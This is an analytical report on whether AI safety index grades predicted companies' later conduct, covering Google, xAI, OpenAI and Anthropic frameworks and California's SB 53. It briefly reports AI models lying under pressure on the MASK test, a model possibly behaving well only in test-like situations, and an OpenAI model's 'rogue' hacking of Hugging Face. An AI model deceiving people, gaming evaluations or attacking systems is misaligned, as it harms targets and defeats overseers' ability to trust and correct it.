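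The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and taken an exploratory look at misalignment. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

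The two replies are compatible, since Google may have thought the framework required nothing new and run extra tests anyway. If those tests covered dangerous capabilities, Google may also have met its own framework, because the rule as Gallagher quotes it is about running evaluations, not publishing them. But "safety evaluations" could equally mean routine checks for offensive answers, and without the results nobody outside the company can tell which.

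Gallagher suspects that the first reply was wrong. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card on 19 February, a week after the update, and she infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model. The timing and the jump in scores fit her inference, but it remains unconfirmed.

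Google's past practice also counts against it. In August 2025 it published a separate model card for the previous version of Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported a score of 34.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that improvement deserved a card, it is hard to see why the much bigger one on ARC-AGI-2 didn't. Google's list of model cards, which runs to November 2026, still has no entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

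SB 53 also required Google to publish a report on the day it released the February update if the update was a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The Midas Project's complaint concerned Google's framework, however, and only Google has the facts needed to determine whether the update met the legal definition.

### What California has enforced

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November 2026 there was apparently no public ruling or fine under SB 53 over either release.

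California did act against OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The state sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct SB 53 prohibits, but the laws cited in its caption are the state's older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

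OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The choice of statutes may reflect how narrow SB 53 is. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to require an incident report under the law. That decision did not settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

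The two February disputes can't count as proven broken commitments unless someone rules on them. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released, so companies judge whether they have followed rules they wrote themselves. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already called for third parties to check every company's compliance with its framework.

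Gallagher cites Dean Ball's view that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set good technical standards. Ball's argument is about who should write the standards, so it is compatible with an outside check on whether companies follow them.

### Counting late and missing cards

To judge how often a company fails to document its models, we need to compare its lapses with its number of releases, rather than rely on a few well-publicised cases. The result depends on which releases count as major.

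Here a major release is the largest model in a new family, or a new mode that outperforms it, if the company offered it to users after 27 November 2024. The definition excludes smaller and cheaper versions, image and audio models, robotics models and Google's small open models. It applies even if the company called a model experimental or denied that it was a frontier model, since otherwise companies could avoid a lapse by relabeling the model. A card is timely if the company published it by the day of release, which is also the deadline in SB 53.

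| Company | Major release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Pro | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks late |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | On time |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | On time |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Deep Think | None of its own |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | On time |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | Published, first date unclear |
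| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | None |
| OpenAI | o3 (with o4-mini) | On time |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | On time |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | On time |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | On time |

Google did not publish a timely card for at least three of seven major releases (43 percent). The share would rise to 57 percent if the card for Gemini 4 Argon was also late. Google's list gives only the date of each card's latest update, which for Argon is 13 October 2026, so it doesn't show whether that card was late.

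OpenAI released one of five models, or 20 percent, without a timely card. That figure is less certain because OpenAI released other models in the period that are not among the five, including GPT-5.6 Sol. If all of those had timely cards, the true share is below 20 percent.

The lapse rates depend heavily on the definition. If Google's explanations hold for Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google has one lapse in five releases. Excluding GPT-4.1 leaves OpenAI with none. A broader definition also lowers Google's rate. Google lists 26 cards for Gemini models from version 2.0 onward, including the small, image and audio models. Adding the two models without cards makes 28, of which three, or 11 percent, had a known lapse.

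The evidence on Anthropic and Meta is too thin for a percentage. Transformer's spring 2025 comparison favoured both over Google. In a review of broken and weakened commitments, Gallagher criticises Anthropic for changing its framework but not for missing cards, and doesn't mention Meta. These omissions are only weak evidence that the two companies published everything on time.

### Whether the grades separated the companies

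The December 2024 grades predicted later conduct fairly well for the top-ranked companies. Anthropic had the only C, and none of these reports describes it as releasing a major model without a card. Google and OpenAI, which both got a D+, each had at least one clear lapse within five months.

The grades did not distinguish the two companies in the middle of the ranking, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both received a D+. Google DeepMind scored 0.23 points higher but later had more lapses on the main count. That gap was too small to support a firm prediction, and a reader who treated the two grades as equal would have expected roughly what happened.

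Among the lowest-ranked companies, a low grade was a poor guide to whether a company would publish its next system card on time. Meta ranked last with an F, yet by Transformer's account it was ahead of Google on publishing cards in early 2025. xAI, one place above Meta with a D-, released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, as its low grade would suggest.

Later editions do not seem to have given better warning. In December 2025 OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, their best grades so far, and within three months both were in disputes over their frameworks. Both scores barely changed in July 2026, when the reviewers could have taken those disputes into account.

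In the same edition, OpenAI ranked first for Risk Assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes this to its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. OpenAI could deserve that credit and still have skipped a safeguard, because testing a model widely is different from acting on the results. The Index averages both into one grade, but a customer who wants to know whether OpenAI will follow its framework next time needs to see them separately.

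## xAI: low grades, missed deadlines and the Grok scandals

The missing system card for Grok 4 was consistent with the D- that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had received in December 2024. The rest of the company's record is harder to match with its grades. xAI came fifth of six companies in December 2024, fourth in both 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index, and seventh of nine in July 2026. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people broke between the last two editions, when xAI held its highest rank but a letter grade of only D. Readers therefore had some warning from the letter grade and less from the rank.

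### A draft framework and two deadlines

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. That month xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft of its *Risk Management Framework*, which, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. xAI wrote that it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", so the draft did not cover any model the company was already selling or building. xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months.

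Wiggers (2025) reported on 13 May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the Midas Project had noticed the missed deadline. The full version is dated 20 August, about three months later than xAI had promised in the draft. Gallagher's figure of six months starts from the Seoul deadline in February.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the two versions of the framework. If xAI was already developing the model in February, neither version applied to it at release. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing reports with Musk's description of AI as more "dangerous than nukes".

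Grok 4 came out too late for the summer edition of the Index, so its release is a fair test of those grades. The reviewers had given xAI 0 points for Risk Assessment, and the Future of Life Institute had advised the company to publish its evaluations in "upcoming model cards". xAI then released Grok 4, its next flagship model, without a model card. The company published its first model card in August, at about the same time as the full framework.

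### The honesty threshold

xAI's August framework (2025) covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage them. One unusually specific threshold relied on MASK, a set of questions that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester puts the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, then compares its answer with what it says without that pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines lying as knowingly making false statements that the model intends others to believe.

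xAI's condition for deploying a system was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A model that lied in 49 percent of the scenarios would pass. The writer of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the condition and objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. On this view xAI had chosen a lenient limit on the wrong quantity. Still, a number has an advantage that most frameworks lack, because anyone who knows a model's score can tell whether the company kept its rule.

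xAI broke the rule about a week later. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a MASK score of 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, since a programmer asking for a bug fix rarely puts a model in the kind of situation that MASK simulates. But xAI's condition applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models increasingly do. xAI could have written an exception into the document, which it had finished a week earlier.

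The public learned of the breach about a month later, when Drew reported it in The Information in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the week California enacted SB 53. Drew credited the discovery to Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of trying to violate its policy "quietly". But Drew based the finding on xAI's own documents, which counts slightly in the company's favour. If xAI had not published the score, outsiders would have had to run the test themselves.

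Its next major model narrowly passed. Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" of 49 percent and places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49 percent is the rate of lying. xAI released Grok 4.1 after 8 November 2025, too late for the December edition of the Index.

The lower score is hard to interpret. xAI said it penalised harmful tendencies when training the later Grok 4.20, in some cases using environments designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It also tested the model on a modified version of MASK. A model trained this way may have become more honest in general, or may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

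### What lifted xAI to fourth place

xAI reached fourth place in July 2025, before it had published either the full framework or a model card. It stayed there in December. The table shows its results in the six domains of the Index, with numerical scores for the two 2025 editions. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
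|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | F, 0.00 | D, 1.18 | D- |
| Current Harms | D | D+, 1.50 | F, 0.57 | F |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D+, 1.50 | D+, 1.50 | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F, 0.23 | F, 0.40 | F |
| Governance and Accountability | F | C-, 1.85 | D, 1.20 | F |
| Information Sharing | C | C+, 2.30 | C, 2.20 | D |
| **Overall** | **D-, 0.75** | **D, 1.23** | **D, 1.17** | **F, 0.65** |

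xAI's biggest gains in July 2025 were in Safety Frameworks and in Governance and Accountability. Its draft framework scored 1.50, the same as Google DeepMind's and Meta's finished ones. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which had no framework, got 0. If the reviewers had also given xAI a 0 for its framework, its overall score would have been 0.98 and it would have finished fifth, behind Meta's 1.06, instead of fourth.

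More surprisingly, xAI's governance score rose to 1.85, second in that domain and ahead of OpenAI (1.70) and Google DeepMind (1.00). The institute says the reviewers gave significant weight to companies' positions on AI regulation. They credited Musk with supporting SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that never became law, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety legislation. xAI's rise in the ranking therefore owed much to a draft and to its chief executive's public stance, neither of which constrained what the company did with its next model. The institute also revised its indicators between the two editions, which may explain some of the improvement.

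The full framework came out in time for the December edition, and the Future of Life Institute listed it as progress xAI had made since the summer. Yet the Safety Frameworks score stayed at 1.50. The reviewers may have scored the draft too generously, or the MASK breach may have offset the credit for a more complete document. They complained that xAI's thresholds had no clear influence on its deployment decisions.

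xAI's place in December depended instead on its Risk Assessment score, which rose from 0 to 1.18. The institute explained that xAI had shared more about how it assessed risks. The increase added 0.20 points to xAI's overall score and made up for most of its losses in Current Harms and governance. Without the increase, xAI would have tied with Alibaba Cloud for last place at 0.98. xAI should have published much of the newly credited information when it released Grok 4.

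Information Sharing, the company's best domain in these three editions, has a similar history. xAI published Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the chatbot's answers, only after two controversial incidents involving alleged unauthorised changes to it. The disclosure was an improvement, and reviewers could credit it under a dedicated indicator, but the Index did not yet have one for the incidents themselves.

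### The sexualised images

The first warning about images came well before the scandal. In May 2025, six weeks before the evidence cut-off for the summer edition, Wiggers cited a recent report that Grok would undress women in photos when asked.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published its *AI Risk Assessment* of Grok in January 2026. The assessment found that Grok had let people create and share nonconsensual deepfakes on a wide scale, including of children and teenagers, and traced the problem back to summer 2025. It also found that teenagers could easily reach features meant for adults, including companions designed for erotic roleplay, and that Grok produced harmful material even in "Kids Mode".

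Part of this conduct predates the cut-off of 8 November 2025, so only what came later, including the peak of the scandal around the turn of the year, can strictly test the December grades. The distinction matters less than usual here because the December edition's seven Current Harms indicators covered four sets of benchmarks, protection against tampering, watermarking and privacy. These gave a reviewer who knew about the undressed photos no obvious place to record them.

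### Letter, rank and domain

xAI's later conduct bore out its low grade. Between its D- in December 2024 and its F in July 2026, the company missed two deadlines for its framework, released a flagship model without safety documents, broke its own deployment rule and had one of the industry's worst scandals.

But a D was a weak warning in December 2025, when five of the eight companies had a D or a D-. The grade placed xAI among the companies with weak safety practices, but it did not show that xAI was the most likely of the five to have a scandal like this one. Higher grades did not guarantee good conduct either, since the reviewers noted lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and Google had contributed to users' deaths.

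The rank was misleading because it put xAI at the top of that group of five. xAI led Z.ai by only 0.05 points, and the five scores are best read as a tie. The letter grades at least grouped the companies together. News coverage makes the ranks prominent, as when Axios reported the July 2026 edition partly as a story of Meta climbing from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anyone who had read the December ranks the same way would have thought xAI the safest choice outside the top three.

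xAI's domain grade for Current Harms, 0.57, was the lowest of the eight companies and 0.43 points below the next lowest, Z.ai's. That gap is more than twice the distance between fourth and eighth place in the overall ranking. The institute attributed xAI's result partly to a very poor showing on HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. A customer worried about what people might do with Grok would have learned more from this grade than from the overall score, in which xAI's better marks for documents and public statements offset it.

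This is encouraging but limited evidence. With six domain grades, at least one will usually fit whatever went wrong, and nobody singled out Current Harms in advance. None of the seven indicators tested whether a model would edit a photograph of a real person. A company that does badly on general safety benchmarks may also take less care with its image tools, but one company's record can't establish that.

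### What the F recorded

In July 2026 the reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms, citing the mass generation of child sexual abuse material and the use of Grok to "nudify" people. The Future of Life Institute kept gathering evidence until months after the scandal, so this grade reflects the scandal rather than predicting it.

The scandal also explains less of the F than the headlines suggest. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December, and even a drop in that score from 0.57 to 0 would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.10 points. The overall score actually fell by 0.52. Without the drop in Current Harms, xAI might have received a D- instead of an F, but it would still have finished seventh.

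Most of the decline came from other domains. xAI's grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, which lowered its score by at least 0.15 points, and its grade for Governance and Accountability fell from a D to an F. This was probably partly because xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Its December answers had described who oversaw whistleblowing and how the company protected employees who reported concerns, none of which xAI had made public, so reviewers in July had much less information. The scandal may also have lowered these grades indirectly, since the reviewers knew about it when grading, but that effect can't be separated from that of the missing survey.

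The F therefore reflects an incident, xAI's silence and some weak policies. It can count as a forecast only of what xAI did after 3 June 2026.

### After the F

xAI had already become more punctual about documents by then. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that it said complied with the California law. The card for Grok 4.20 followed in April. These count against the D of December 2025 as a forecast, at least for documents, while the image scandal counts in its favour.

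The next version of the framework is dated 30 June 2026, so it is one of the first pieces of evidence that can test the F grade. In it, xAI (2026) refers to risk management standards from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and the international body ISO, and says it applies its process "as appropriate" from training until after deployment. The company expects "significant changes" to the framework as its models improve.

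xAI updates its framework every six months, which is better than you would expect from a company with an F for governance. The F can't have caused this, because the update came out a week before the grades. The annual review required by SB 53 is a more likely reason, and it would have applied to xAI whatever its grade.

Besides publishing late in 2025, xAI set aside a clear numerical rule in its August framework within a week. The reviewers' main advice in July 2026 was to link deployment decisions to the framework's thresholds, so the most useful evidence about the F would be what xAI does when a model crosses one of them.

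## Anthropic and the weakening of safety frameworks by the top-graded companies

In September 2023, before any rival had a framework, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what it would do if one of its models crossed a danger threshold. Gallagher calls the policy the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI developer had made. Anthropic came first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index. In February 2026, twelve weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced Anthropic's C+ in the December edition, the company dropped the policy's central commitment.

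### What Anthropic had promised

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the last form of the promise. It sets thresholds for abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous, such as giving people with a basic science education significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would test each notably more capable model and, if it couldn't show that the model fell well short of a threshold, would treat the model as having crossed it.

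A model that reached the weapons threshold needed the ASL-3 Standard (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not provide these protections at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those also fell short, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. Meanwhile, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

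A footnote allowed an exception if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

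### Three earlier revisions

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported a few lapses, which it describes on its web page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026, last updated in May). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The first version of the policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer between tests, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to ensure that buffer. The company judged that these lapses had posed little risk to anyone. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the buffer as a fixed requirement.

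Each change had a reason, since rushing tests makes them worse. But in both cases the company changed the rule to match its practice. Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing a three-day delay that outsiders would hardly have noticed and that would not have breached a vaguer policy.

In version 2.1, which followed in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

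Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but it no longer required Anthropic to defend the weights against the staff it excluded, who were best placed to steal them.

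Anthropic called this a minor revision. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. This reasoning is plausible for amateur weapon-makers, though a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

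The timing is more suspicious than the argument. Version 2.2 still describes all of Anthropic's models as needing only ASL-2 protections, and the company activated the next level, ASL-3, later the same month. Anthropic therefore removed a requirement from the ASL-3 standard at most about two weeks before it first had to meet that standard.

Anthropic received a C in the Index's first edition in December 2024, the best grade among the six companies. It then trimmed its safety framework slightly in March 2025 and again in May. Both revisions fell between the evidence cut-offs of the first two editions, so they can be used to test whether that grade predicted later conduct. Anthropic's score rose from 2.13 to 2.64 in the second edition, although the institute had changed its indicators in the meantime. Stelling and colleagues later gave their top score to the version of the framework with the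 narrower security standard.

### A second framework for California

SB 53 could have made the pause commitment legally binding. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the law binds Anthropic only to vague promises and leaves its detailed ones voluntary. She expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because she believes the company designed it to be easy to pass.

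Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. It wanted to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk, and SB 53 defines that risk with its own thresholds. A company may reasonably not want to rewrite its main safety policy each time a state or country passes a law with different definitions.

If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under SB 53, California could have enforced the pause clause from 1 January until the company changed it on 24 February. The law would still have allowed the change, since developers can revise their frameworks if they publish and justify the revisions, and Anthropic published its reasons the same day. The public therefore lost less than eight weeks of legal protection, along with the precedent of a leading company accepting its own strictest rules as legally binding.

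### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the two versions.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
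|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training of models as capable or more so; withdraw the model if temporary measures fail | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board | The same two, but the board must approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks |
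| Regular reporting | Summaries of evaluations when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly check of procedures, plus advice from experts | Yearly check of procedures, plus a published review of some Risk Reports |

An appendix describes the two scenarios in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor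 with such a model has good safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good.

The appendix does not promise a delay in the intermediate case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that a careful developer might pause in this case while others press ahead, and that although this has not yet happened, "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Version 2.2 made pausing the default, with a possible exception if a competitor was reckless, but version 3.0 makes pausing the exception.

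Anthropic did add new duties. It must state in its Risk Reports whether its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must show a nearly unredacted version to outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. The reviewers must publish their comments and may criticise Anthropic publicly. Anthropic also sets public goals for security, alignment and other areas in its roadmap, and grades its own progress.

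These duties mostly concern what Anthropic must disclose, while the duty it dropped limited what it could build. The roadmap goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". Outside review was also not yet compulsory, because none of Anthropic's models in February 2026 met the conditions for it. The company said it was already running trials of such reviews.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that the policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed the company to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months. The company had also met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost.

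Anthropic said the thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a US research organisation, which describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of passing, but said it preferred to change the policy openly.

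Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, as saying that the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities. Finding that they did might have forced it to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

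Karnofsky's argument is the more troubling of the two for a rater. If strict thresholds tempt a company to test leniently, a framework that scores well for its thresholds may produce worse information about the models. There is a hint of this problem in Anthropic's record. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have meant little extra work for Anthropic, though the next ones up demanded more. It mainly required security that the company already had and a written argument about the risks, and the company published a report of that kind anyway.

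The critics reply that a commitment is meant to hold under this kind of pressure. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached that point. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of its reviewers as writing that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel was likely to judge the change harshly. Gallagher takes Anthropic's argument seriously. She thinks the policy failed because it bound only one company, and she wants an outside body to write standards for all of them.

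### Is a published revision a breach?

The policy's text allowed the change. Version 2.2 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approve them, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance. Karnofsky (2026) points out in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. No public record shows that Anthropic trained or released a model in violation of the pause clause while it was in force.

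Anthropic may have departed slightly from its own amendment procedure. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, it promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Version 3.0 was published on the day it took effect, which its new text allows. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic's web page lists marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, so the largest change is the hardest to trace line by line.

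The stronger case for a breach rests on what Anthropic led people to believe. Version 2.2 describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also says that Anthropic had committed to pause. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz's list of abandoned commitments, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), includes one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made them.

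The two sides are partly talking about different promises. Anthropic kept its written promise, which included the right to amend, but not the one many people had heard, and it had done little to correct them. On balance, the revision is better described as a weakened framework than a broken commitment, because a company that changes its rules openly and gives reasons leaves outsiders better informed than one that ignores its rules.

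The verdict on the ranking depends on this choice. If a revision counts as a breach, the company with the best grade broke the most important promise in the industry within months of getting it, and the Index gave readers no warning. If a revision doesn't count, Anthropic's record of keeping written commitments is better than that of xAI, which ignored its honesty threshold while the threshold was in force, and arguably better than that of OpenAI, whose release of GPT-5.3-Codex critics consider a violation. The ranking then looks fairly accurate. (Neither reading takes in the incidents during Anthropic's tests in 2026, which are a different kind of outcome.)

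If the revision counts as a weakening of the framework, the result for the Index is mixed. A reader who took the C+ to mean that Anthropic would explain itself in public and keep its pause commitment would have been right only about the public explanation.

Although the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, the company's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 in the following edition. Even a Safety Frameworks grade one full letter lower would have lowered the overall score by only about 0.17 points. Anthropic still had the highest grade in the domain, a B-. The reviewers may well have been right that its framework remained the best of the nine, but anyone who followed only the overall scores would have missed the most important change any company made to a framework that year.

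### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had a D+ in the first edition of the Index, which came out before the revision, and a C in the next.

The reviewers quoted by the Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at the other two leading US companies by 3 June 2026. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the institute advised the company to reverse this. The reviewers wrote that Meta had also backslid on its pause commitment and that its framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk".

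Some of the same companies made their frameworks more thorough but less binding. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and models the company uses only internally. Meta's describes threats in more detail. Anthropic added its reports and roadmap. Raters will see these frameworks as improving if they credit coverage and detail, but as declining if they consider only what would make the company stop.

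The reviewers feared that if each company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, one careless developer could free all the others to do the same. They summarised the shared logic of these competitor clauses as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". A clause in Anthropic's appendix partly addresses this concern. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, though this need not include delaying a model. Whether competitor clauses raise or lower standards depends on which company the others follow.

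By July 2026, the four companies with the highest grades had all weakened a pause commitment. None of the other five appears in the reviewers' list. If weakening counts as bad conduct, the rank correlation between grade and conduct across the nine companies is about -0.87 (with ties averaged). This is the lowest value possible when four companies share one outcome and five share the other.

That correlation is very weak evidence about which companies are safe. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a framework, so they had no pause commitment to weaken. xAI had one, but its record was no better because it broke a deployment rule instead of rewriting it. The reviewers had also seen the retreats before they assigned the July grades, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the grades predicted them.

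A fairer comparison includes only the companies that had made the promise. All four weakened it, with grades ranging from Anthropic's C+ to Meta's D+, so readers could not have used the grades to predict which of them would keep it.

### A forecast from incentives

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this without grading any companies. In July 2024, five months before the first Index, they argued that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's summary, they reasoned that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and chip suppliers who pay for it will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. On this view, even a company that begins with a real concern for safety must act much like a profit maximiser to keep their support.

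This predicted the fate of the pause commitments better than any grade did. It implied that Anthropic's position would matter more than its character, and that it would face the same pressure as everyone else. Karnofsky and Kaplan describe that pressure from inside the company, though they stress competitors more than investors. The two sources of pressure are hard to separate, since a company that falls behind its rivals also becomes less attractive to investors.

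Hermle and Leicht's forecast fits the details less well. Anthropic kept its policy when it first became inconvenient, in May 2025. It narrowed the ASL-3 standard, met it, and judged the burden reasonable. It also kept the framework when it replaced the pause commitment with new obligations. The forecast gives no date or measure of inconvenience, so almost any later weakening would confirm it. And because it applies equally to every company, it can't help a customer choose between them, as grades are meant to do.

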